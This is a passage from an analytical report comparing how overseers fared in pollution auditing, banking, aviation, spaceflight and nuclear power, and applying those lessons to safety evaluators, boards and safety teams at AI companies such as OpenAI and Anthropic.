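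The three-year rotation limit on its own had already failed to prevent false reports there, presumably because a plant that lost one lenient auditor could find another. Rotation protects against capture only if someone other than the overseen company chooses the replacement.

The researchers also tested a simpler remedy, more government inspections. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes how recently retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections did not clearly reduce pollution because sanctions were still several steps away. These results were preliminary, and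 the estimates are too imprecise to prove that better audits work better than more inspections.

The test lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors over time. Gujarat's regulator still thought the results were good enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in who audits whom.

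### Bias that the overseer does not notice

Gujarat's auditors almost certainly knew that the figures they made up were false, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, were more worried about professionals who believe what they report. Their theory of "moral seduction" holds that people are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. Penalties for lying would do little to prevent this, because the people affected think they are reporting honestly.

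Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for such bias in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the others 21%. The gap is modest and might not have appeared in a somewhat different sample. But it appeared even though there was no real client or money at stake and the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had recently arrived from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form had the word "bias" in its title.

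In the second experiment, 112 people recruited in Pittsburgh were put into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, to bargain over an imaginary company. Each adviser also gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, which the client never saw, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million set by a panel of professors. The advisers' estimates still favoured their own side, averaging $17.6 million for sellers' advisers and $9.8 million for buyers' advisers.

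Moore and colleagues expected the bias to grow with the adviser's financial interest, but they found no detectable difference between advisers who received a flat fee, a share of the outcome or the hope of more work. A third experiment varied how well adviser and client knew each other, from never meeting to chatting for a few minutes, and again found no significant effect. Each condition had only about 19 advisers, so the experiments could have missed real effects of pay and friendship. Advisers who never met their client showed a bias of $1.4 million, against $3.5 million for the rest, though chance could explain the difference. A few minutes of conversation also creates much less familiarity than sharing an office for a year.

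Advisers knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the third experiment, sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $1.1 million, but their estimates were $2.4 million above the professors' figure. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.6 million, but their estimates were $2.6 million below the professors' figure. When offered a bet that they were within $1.5 million of the right answer, 57% took it, but only 25% of all the advisers were that close.

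METR's disclosure of its ties to AI companies is useful to readers, but these results suggest that admitting a bias does not correct it. An employee overseeing their own company is in an even harder position, because they work for it every day.

A bonus for accuracy seems to have helped in Gujarat but did not cure the bias in Pittsburgh. This is probably because the Gujarat auditors no longer had a client to please by the time the bonus was introduced, while the Pittsburgh advisers still did. If so, changing whom the overseer works for should come before adjusting the pay. The Pittsburgh bias was also different from deliberate fabrication and may respond less to money.

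### State and federal examiners in the same bank

Outsiders differ in whom they answer to, and American banking offers an unusually clear way to see the effect. Since a 1994 law, state and federal examiners have alternated at many state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule determines who comes, neither examiner systematically sees a bank when it is in worse shape. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) uses this rotation to compare the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank under the same rules.

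Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly undid this by raising ratings more often when their turn came. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010 and left out banks already in the two worst rating classes. Amit Seru, one of the four economists who did the study, said including those banks did not change the result.

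Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and showed lower profits, which probably means they were admitting losses and making provision for them. In states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones, more banks failed and more were unable to repay the government's rescue money after the 2008 crisis. The rotation can't prove that leniency caused the failures, since a weak local economy could produce both. But the gap between the two examiners also helped predict which banks would get into serious trouble, so the tougher examiners were probably right more often.

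Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to work there later. Their leniency had more to do with local unemployment, which suggests that they were reluctant to be strict with lenders when their own state was doing badly. Shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed. None of this involves corruption, and an examiner who worries about local jobs is being loyal to the local public. California is in a comparable position with AI companies, many of which have their headquarters there.

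The data poorly fit the argument, made by defenders of shared supervision, that a bank benefits from both state examiners' local knowledge and federal examiners' broader view. If the two had been dividing the work sensibly, state examiners would have had little reason to reverse federal downgrades, and the difference between them would not have widened during local downturns, when strictness mattered most.

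The study also found that alternation was considerably more lenient than the earlier system, in which both examiners came every period. Each turn by the lenient examiner weakened the effect of the strict one's work, even though rotation is usually a remedy for capture, as in Tirole's case for keeping relationships short. An AI company that alternated between a demanding evaluator and an easy one could get the same result, and it would probably have some influence over the order in which they came.

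### Outside directors and the price of information

Federal examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books, whereas outside directors depend much more on what managers tell them. Outside directors' contribution is hard to measure because companies choose their boards. A struggling firm may appoint outsiders to reassure investors, and a simple comparison between firms would then make the outsiders look bad.

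Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided most of this problem by studying companies that new US regulations had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved after outsiders joined if information about the company was easy to get, but worsened if it was hard to get. In an earlier draft, they explain the decline by saying that poorly informed directors may push a firm down unprofitable paths.

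A leading AI company must be among the hardest for outsiders to learn about, because its most important facts are technical and secret. The finding therefore suggests that filling its board with outsiders would hurt performance for shareholders, which is what the study measured. But a director who delays a dangerous launch might well reduce that performance too. The study's finding that the same kind of director can help or harm depending on what they can find out applies better to safety oversight. Evaluators with internal access who report to the board could make it easier for outside directors to get the information they need.

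More monitoring by a board can also weaken its advice. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied companies where most independent directors sat on at least two of the board's three main committees. These companies overpaid their chief executives less, were more likely to replace them after poor results, and manipulated their earnings less, but their boards gave weaker strategic advice. Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards roughly predicts this, though the cause may be directors' shortage of time as much as managers' reluctance to confide in them. Because companies choose how to divide committee work, the study is weaker evidence about causes than one based on forced changes.

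*The changing nature of corporate board activity* says the evidence that compulsory reforms improved boards is inconclusive, and suggests this may be because the rules moved more work into committees made up entirely of independent directors. Those directors may be more willing than others to question managers, but they have fewer chances to do so if they spend their time in meetings that managers don't attend. The two outsiders on the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board could have the same problem unless safety staff regularly attend its meetings.

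### Rank for an insider

Banks also employ their own overseers, usually under a chief risk officer, whose job resembles that of a head of safety because it involves telling the traders and lenders who bring in the money to take fewer risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) examined how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised risk management and built an index of its strength and independence. The index largely measures the risk officer's standing, for example whether the officer was a senior executive and how their pay compared with the chief executive's.

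In a later version of their paper, which followed banks from 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with high scores before the 2008 crisis had less exposure to extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses and, encouragingly, higher profits in the next. This is the best statistical evidence in favour of insiders.

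This is still a correlation. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so the board's caution could explain the result. Measuring the index before the crisis rules out only the possibility that the officers' standing was a response to the losses. The study also compares strong insiders with weak ones, so it cannot show that either does better than an outsider. For AI companies, it gives some support to making the safety officer senior and giving that person a vote on releases, as Anthropic does, instead of relying on a committee that only recommends. However, a bank's losses reach its own shareholders fairly quickly, while much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people, so the link between strong controls and profit may be weaker in AI.

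A company can also give a reformer rank by making that person chief executive. Karaevli and Zajac's *When Do Outsider CEOs Generate Strategic Change?* (2013) examines successions at US airlines and chemical companies. Outsiders brought more change than insiders mainly where the company was stable, with good results and an orderly handover. This suggests that outsiders will find it hardest to change much during a crisis, which is when boards are often tempted to appoint them. A company that wants an outsider to rebuild its safety work might do better to appoint one while the company is stable.

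In *Solve the Succession Crisis by Growing Inside-Outside Leaders* (2007), Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School thought the best candidates for chief executive were insiders who had kept enough distance to see what needed changing. In his analysis of 1,800 successions, companies performed better under chief executives promoted from within, though this may be partly because healthy companies are more likely to promote insiders. Bower did not measure safety, and adopting a new strategy is different from making a reform that reduces the company's sales. His description would still fit a safety researcher who had left for a government institute and returned to lead the team.

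### Who finds the fraud

All the studies so far measured how well a particular overseer did. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, instead started with all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had exposed each one. In this draft of the study, employees exposed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, and the media and auditors 14% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices financial markets, exposed 6%.

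People whose job was to look for fraud exposed only 35% of the frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditing and boards, and slightly more than half afterwards. Dyck and colleagues say that these official monitors had improved, but the period after the law was short and followed a run of scandals that would have made any auditor more alert.

A large company has thousands of employees and one auditor, so a given employee was still far less likely than the auditor to expose a fraud. These shares also leave out frauds that nobody found and frauds that never happened because the auditor was coming, so an auditor who deterred all fraud would have a share of zero.

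In a later version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues (2009) examined what leads someone to become a whistleblower. Access to information and money both made a significant difference. Concern for reputation was generally a weak motive, except among journalists covering large cases. Whistleblowers who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of what the government recovers. In the 2007 draft, the researchers found that these rewards helped expose fraud without producing more frivolous lawsuits.

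Employees of AI companies also have inside information, but rewarding them for reporting problems may be harder than rewarding fraud whistleblowers. A fraud whistleblower can point to a broken law and a sum of money, and a court eventually decides who was right. An employee who thinks a test for dangerous biological knowledge was too easy may have no broken law to point to, and the company may sincerely disagree.

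### Pollutants, loans and models

In Gujarat, the auditor and the re-checker measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks of each other, and compared the result with a legal limit. When the auditor's readings repeatedly favoured the plant, dishonesty or neglect was the natural explanation. Two honest evaluators of an AI model, however, can get different results because one wrote better prompts or gave the model more attempts. There is also no agreed threshold for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

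Noise of this kind makes a lenient evaluator hard to detect. Suppose that two honest verdicts on the same model typically differ by one standard deviation, and that a captured evaluator shifts each verdict in the company's favor by 0.3 standard deviations, about the average gap between auditors and re-checkers in Gujarat. Distinguishing that shift from ordinary disagreement would take about 44 pairs of verdicts. Duflo and colleagues had more than 500 pairs of readings from plants under the old rules alone. A company that released six major models a year, with one overall verdict on each, would need more than seven years to produce 44 pairs.

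The banking data suggest that vague standards leave more room for bias. Examiners rate banks on six things, including capital, earnings and management quality. Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners on all six, but the gap was largest for management, where Agarwal and colleagues thought examiners had the most discretion. Safety evaluations also involve a great deal of discretion. The first experiment by Moore and colleagues is closer to AI evaluation than the Gujarat audits are, because it used cases that accounting rules did not settle.

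Bank examiners' ratings are also easier to check, because borrowers repay or default, and within a few years researchers can compare a rating with what happened to the bank. A judgment that an AI model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe could be badly wrong and still look right for as long as no catastrophe happens. Near misses and minor incidents give some feedback, but they may be poor evidence about the rare events that worry people most.

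Gujarat has since reduced its dependence on auditors by installing devices that send live readings of soot and dust to the regulator. Researchers then used the devices to test a market in pollution permits in Surat, and plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under ordinary regulation, J-PAL reports. Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?*, which covers the 2025 version of the study, reports that the market also lowered the plants' costs of reducing pollution. Continuous records of how people use an AI model could similarly replace some of the work of auditors, though someone would still have to judge which uses are dangerous.

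Random assignment and central payment, two parts of the Gujarat reform, could carry over to AI because they don't depend on precise measurement. But they need a supply of interchangeable overseers. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities, and each has its own speciality. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one certainly would in AI. Longer assignments also give auditors and company staff more time to become friends, though the company still would not have chosen its auditor.

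Re-checks would only partly work for AI evaluations. A second evaluator could run the same test on the same version of a model, read the logs and check whether the first reported the results correctly. This would catch invented or careless results at moderate cost. It would miss a badly designed test that both evaluators ran as written, and disputes between overseers and safety teams are often about test design.

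## Inquiries into overseers in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and banking

Investigators of accidents and scandals read internal emails and question the people involved, so they can sometimes find out how an overseer lost a particular argument. Statistics can show that an overseer was lenient, but they seldom show this detail. Several of the overseers that investigators have examined resemble ones that AI companies have or may soon have, including employees who act for a regulator and outsiders who work in the company's offices.

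### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each new American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Boeing has had this permission, called an Organization Designation Authorization, since 2009. More than 1,000 people at the company approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays and promotes them, so they are insiders doing the work of an outside regulator. The FAA benefits from their expertise, since it could hardly hire that many people who know Boeing's aircraft as well.

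The 737 MAX severely tested this arrangement. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down in certain conditions. After an 18-month investigation, Democratic congressional staff reported in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor's reading and had concealed the software from pilots. Boeing had also not classed MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have drawn more scrutiny from the FAA. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not disclose this, and the rules did not require it to.

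The committee found several cases in which certifying employees failed to give the FAA important safety information, and in some of these an employee had raised the concern only inside Boeing, according to AirInsight, an aviation news site. Fear may be part of the reason. In an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, almost two years before the first crash, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a letter to colleagues from DeFazio and Larsen, the two Democrats who led the inquiry. These figures don't measure how often pressure changed a decision. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on the certifying staff in June 2019 and March 2020, after both crashes, Claims Journal (2020) reported.

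The committee found that FAA managers had also overruled their own technical staff "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. That may well be true, and the staff took it as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. An AI company could likewise follow its published safety policy fully and still release a dangerous model.

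Congress ordered a further review of delegated certification. Over a year, an expert panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents for the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Boeing had by then changed who managed the certifying staff, and the panel thought this had reduced interference. But managers could still punish people through their salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones. A supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's certification work. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether the new protections worked, but Boeing did not supply any.

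FAA staff told the panel of cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the certifying employees and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. The panel did not date these cases, so some may predate the reforms. It recommended that FAA managers be required to consult their own team before settling a disputed point, and that Boeing set up investigations independent enough for staff to trust. Many employees doubted that Boeing's anonymous reporting system was really anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, who might then investigate a complaint from within the manager's own chain of command.

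The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the agency's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing alone. It is too early to know whether they will change much, and Boeing executives' financial incentives still favor other goals over safety. Product safety made up only about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

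When a government relies on tests run by an AI company's safety team, that team is in much the same position as Boeing's certifying staff. The main difference is that Boeing's staff have a formal duty to the FAA, so an AI safety team would probably have less protection.

### NASA's safety staff and the programme that paid them

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers saw the strike on video soon afterwards and asked for images of the wing in orbit, but Shuttle Program managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without images that might have shown the damage. Safety staff belonged to all three groups that dealt with the strike but said very little.

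The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames much of this silence on money. NASA's safety offices depended on the Shuttle Program for most of their funding, and a programme in effect chose how much safety work to buy. The manager of the Shuttle Program had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four overlapping safety posts and was supposed to independently assess his own activities. The safety staff also couldn't do their own detailed analyses, so the other side in meetings almost always knew more than they did.

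NASA's records also showed the effect. The agency listed 4,222 items on the shuttle whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. Foam had fallen off so often without causing a disaster that managers had come to treat the loss of foam as a maintenance problem.

Outsiders had identified the funding problem long before. The presidential commission that investigated the 1986 explosion of the shuttle Challenger called for a safety office independent of the programmes, with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but gave it no direct authority and left the funding unchanged. In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that safety staff got most of their funding from the activities they oversaw. A review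 team repeated the point about independence in 1999. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for each launch, so that it could stop any launch. These reviewers had the expertise to find the fault and enough independence to report it publicly, but none could make NASA act.

Outside reviewers could also be wrong. Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1967, after three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test. In 1996 the panel examined a contract that moved a great deal of safety work from NASA to a private company, and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. The 1999 team warned about the contractor-run operation that resulted from that contract.

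The Columbia board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority that would write the technical standards and have sole power to grant waivers. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to fly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The power to define an anomaly might have mattered most for Columbia, because once managers had classified foam strikes as a maintenance issue, nobody had to justify flying despite them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has much less power, since it can only make recommendations.

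Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, told a congressional hearing why he wanted a permanent body. He said pressure over cost and schedule would return within a year or 18 months, and that NASA shouldn't then have to rely on senior managers to step in, SpaceNews reported. This is a good argument against leaving safety disputes to a chief executive, even one who cares about safety, because someone has to bring each dispute to them. During Columbia's flight, worried engineers sent each other emails that never reached the managers running the mission.

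### Submarine reactors and Air Force rockets

The board compared NASA with organisations that it thought handled danger well. One was Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors on US warships from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948, according to a later director's testimony reproduced on NR-HA, a website about the programme's history. Its staff are insiders in that they belong to the Navy and the Department of Energy, but they set limits that the captains and crews who run the reactors must follow.

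The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, which makes it hard to wait out an unwelcome decision. Contractors submit written recommendations after other engineers have reviewed them, and Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement. If nobody dissents, managers have to look for objections themselves. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Navy also keeps technical decisions and their funding separate from the managers who worry about cost and schedule.

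At Naval Reactors, the people in charge of the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, so nobody has to persuade them to listen to a safety team. There is no separate safety department to catch the engineers' mistakes. At most AI companies, one group builds the models and another assesses the risks. Copying Naval Reactors would mean making senior model developers responsible for safety and no longer responsible for launch dates.

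The Navy started SUBSAFE, its programme against submarine flooding, two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. A manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from both the office that owns the requirement and the separate office that verifies compliance.

An outsider, the Aerospace Corporation, did well in the board's third comparison. This research centre, which has about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, checks rockets for the US Air Force. Its engineers follow a launch from the first design requirements to the post-flight analysis, and they send the Air Force a formal letter when they judge the rocket ready. They are much like embedded evaluators, except that they work for the customer rather than the rocket's builder. A government that bought AI services on a large scale could hire evaluators on the same terms.

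The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches that the Aerospace Corporation had checked, against 14.6% for commercial ones. This is evidence that checking helps, but the rockets may also have differed in design and maturity, which could explain part of the gap. For Naval Reactors, the board cited more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the true rate were one accident in 1,800 reactor-years, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no accidents in that time. The accident rate must therefore be very low, but careful design and constant training probably contributed as much as oversight did.

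The board may also have been inclined to admire the Navy. Its executive secretary had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters for 33 years, and its support staff included five other people from the programme, according to NR-HA's *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*. Their presence is a reason for caution about the comparison that flatters the Navy. It doesn't weaken the findings about NASA's funding, which earlier reviewers had reached without them. The director of Naval Reactors was also cautious, telling Congress that he was not qualified to suggest changes at NASA.

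NASA was already studying the Navy's methods when Columbia launched in January 2003. It had begun a joint study of them in August 2002, and its staff were visiting Naval Reactors in early 2003, according to NASA (2003). Learning how a better overseer works did not help NASA's safety staff while the Shuttle Program still controlled their funding.

Naval Reactors also has advantages that no AI company shares. It has no competitor trying to launch first, and engineers have understood the main dangers of its technology for decades. AI companies could copy its separation of safety from schedules now, but AI does not yet have a real equivalent of its detailed technical requirements.

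### Inspectors who worked at the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the United States. The government pays them, and NRC policy normally limits them to seven years at one site so that they don't grow too close to the staff. In theory, this gives them an insider's view of the plant while keeping them independent of the company that runs it.

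Having a resident inspector at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not stop acid from eating through the reactor's steel lid. In March 2002 workers found a hole of 20 to 30 square inches that went through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the job, still held in the high-pressure cooling water. GAO (2004) published a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that a resident inspector had seen during the refuelling outage of 2000.

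The inspector probably lacked the knowledge to interpret the evidence. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, tests had shown that leaking acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year. At that rate, a hole as deep as the one at Davis-Besse could form in about 20 months, less than the time between the two outages. Some people at the NRC knew of these tests, but most of the staff did not. The NRC and the industry believed that the acid would dry into harmless crystals. An evaluator at an AI company could similarly read a log that shows a serious problem and miss it because they don't know about relevant research that a colleague at another institute has.

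The NRC's headquarters came closer to acting. After cracks appeared at a similar plant, it asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their reactor lids by the end of 2001. By late November, inspections had found cracks at every other plant of the same type, but Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its spring refuelling outage. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down by December 31. After FirstEnergy sent more information, the NRC accepted a compromise and let the reactor run until February 16, with extra precautions.

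The compromise left a badly damaged reactor running for almost seven more weeks, although nobody knew about the damage at the time. The NRC had used its legal power to stop the plant as a bargaining position, and that was just enough to make FirstEnergy shut down earlier than it had planned and inspect all the vulnerable parts. Workers found the hole as a result of those inspections.

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage could have been prevented. It criticised the agency for failing to connect the information it had and for accepting several of the industry's key assumptions without checking them. Groups of plant owners had argued in the early 1990s that routine inspections would find leaking acid long before it did serious harm, and the NRC had agreed. Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned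 Task Force*.

The industry also inspects itself. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to review each site. These reviewers are experts, but they also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. People from the same industry tend to share its assumptions, and the owners' groups show how widely a mistaken one can spread. AI evaluators who trained at the same few companies could share the blind spots of the teams they assess, even if they are honest.

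### Examiners inside the banks

Anthropic has likened the METR staff it admitted in 2026 to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest banks, failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. The New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why, and gave him unlimited access on the understanding that the results would stay secret.

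In his 2009 review, Beim blamed the New York Fed's own culture, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprinted ProPublica investigation. He found that examiners deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their bosses, whose push for consensus weakened individual findings. He advised the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up and to encourage them when they did.

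Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with long experience in bank compliance, seemed to be that kind of expert. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 and placed her at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says that her superiors at the Fed pressed her to change the finding. The Fed dismissed her after seven months, and she sued. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

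The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra solely for her performance and rejected her allegations about its supervision. Goldman Sachs said it had a way of handling conflicts of interest. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, ruling that the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so no court decided who was right about Goldman Sachs.

One disputed dismissal is weak evidence of capture, since an examiner can be outspoken and also mistaken. Beim's review is stronger evidence because he spoke to many employees and the New York Fed had requested it. It also describes a kind of capture that can occur without friendship with bankers or hope of a job at a bank. The state examiners' leniency was associated with local unemployment, while the New York Fed's came largely from a wish to agree with colleagues. Barring evaluators from later jobs at AI companies would not address that wish.

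### Disasters as evidence

Apart from the board's comparisons with the Navy and the Air Force, the evidence from these inquiries comes from failures, which limits what it can prove. Suppose that 80% of organisations with dangerous technology pay their safety staff out of the budgets those staff oversee. Investigators would find this arrangement in about 80% of the organisations that had disasters, even if it made no difference. To show that it does harm, they would also need to know how common it is in organisations that have had no disaster, and hardly anyone investigates those.

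Successful oversight also attracts little attention. The other plants that found cracks in 2001 repaired them, and few people outside the industry have heard about it. Inquiries therefore make overseers in general look worse than they are.

Hindsight also distorts investigators' judgments. Foam had struck shuttles on many flights, and the inspector at Davis-Besse must have seen a lot of harmless rust. Investigators who already know which warning was real can easily underestimate how hard it was to pick out. They can be more confident about who paid whom, who reported to whom and who had the power to say no, because those facts were fixed before anything went wrong.

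### Why some overseers prevailed

| Overseer | Who controlled pay and career | Power to stop work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certifying staff | Boeing | Could withhold approval, but FAA managers could overrule them | Some kept concerns inside the company |
| NASA's shuttle safety staff | Largely the Shuttle Program | No independent power to halt a launch | Stayed mostly silent about the foam strike |
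| Naval Reactors | The Navy and the Department of Energy, apart from the fleet's managers | Sets the limits within which ships operate | No reactor accident in 5,500 reactor-years |
| Aerospace Corporation | The Air Force's research funding | Certifies to the customer that a rocket is ready | Fewer failures than commercial launches |
| NRC at Davis-Besse | The government | Could order a shutdown | Compromised on the date, then found the damage |
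| New York Fed examiners | The New York Fed | Only through their superiors | Superiors weakened their findings |

Overseers seem to need a separate budget, but having one is clearly not enough. Oversight failed at Boeing and NASA, where overseers lacked one, but the NRC's inspectors and the New York Fed's examiners also failed, even though the companies they watched didn't pay their salaries. Being an insider or an outsider doesn't explain which overseers failed either, since each group includes a success and several failures.

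The overseers with the best records did not have to prove that something was dangerous. A Navy ship stays within its limits unless Naval Reactors agrees to change them, and the Air Force expects a letter before it launches. By contrast, NASA's engineers had to prove that Columbia was damaged, and the NRC had to justify a shutdown at Davis-Besse to a company that wanted to keep the plant running. SecureBio similarly had four days to find out whether OpenAI's Astra model was dangerous. A rule against releasing a model until the evaluator has finished would help such an evaluator more than greater expertise would.

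Technical depth matters because it lets an overseer challenge the claims of the organisation it oversees. The Aerospace Corporation could run its own tests, whereas NASA's safety staff had to rely on other people's analyses. The people examining the evidence also need access to that expertise, as the case of the inspector at Davis-Besse shows. For AI companies, this favours evaluators with their own computing power and regular contact with outside researchers over a lone expert who has neither.

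Rank is the hardest factor to judge, because the overseers who lost often worked for powerful organisations. In aviation and banking, the people closest to the evidence were overruled by their own superiors. A company that can't persuade an examiner can try the examiner's boss, who has a wider relationship with the company to protect. Staff at METR and the other AI evaluators also have bosses, who negotiate the next round of access. Staff who disagree with how their organisation has softened a finding should therefore be free to publish their dissent alongside it.

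## The record of staff, committees and boards inside AI companies

No AI company has yet been through an inquiry like the one into Columbia, but a lawsuit brought OpenAI close. Elon Musk, who helped found the company and later started a competitor, sued it, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, executives and directors had to describe under oath how they had overseen one another. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that chief executive Sam Altman was untrustworthy, so the testimony covers his faults more fully than his reasons for what he did.

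The useful evidence about internal disputes comes from OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic. Disputes at other companies are harder to follow. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model in spring 2025, but outsiders can't tell from the delay whether a safety team had pressed for earlier publication. Even less is publicly known about such disputes at Microsoft and Meta.

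### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit with a public mission and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they were poorly informed. Former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

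OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence against Altman, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman about accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations.

OpenAI's board voted Altman out for not being "consistently candid" with it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that within days, 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. He returned, and new directors gradually replaced the old ones. A later investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but the investigation reportedly gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

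The episode shows that a board needs more than a vote to dismiss a chief executive, because employees can block the dismissal by threatening to leave together. It doesn't show whether a board could force through a safety reform, because the directors had not asked for one. Murati thought Altman had deceived her and others, but she wanted him to stay, pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart. A board that wants to dismiss a chief executive over a safety dispute would probably need to persuade people like her first, which would be hard to do in secret.

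### Teams that OpenAI closed or moved

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. By May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI was closing the team and spreading its work across other research groups. Leike complained that the team had been "struggling for compute". The team had wanted only what OpenAI had publicly promised, but it could not enforce that promise because the people who made it also controlled the computers.

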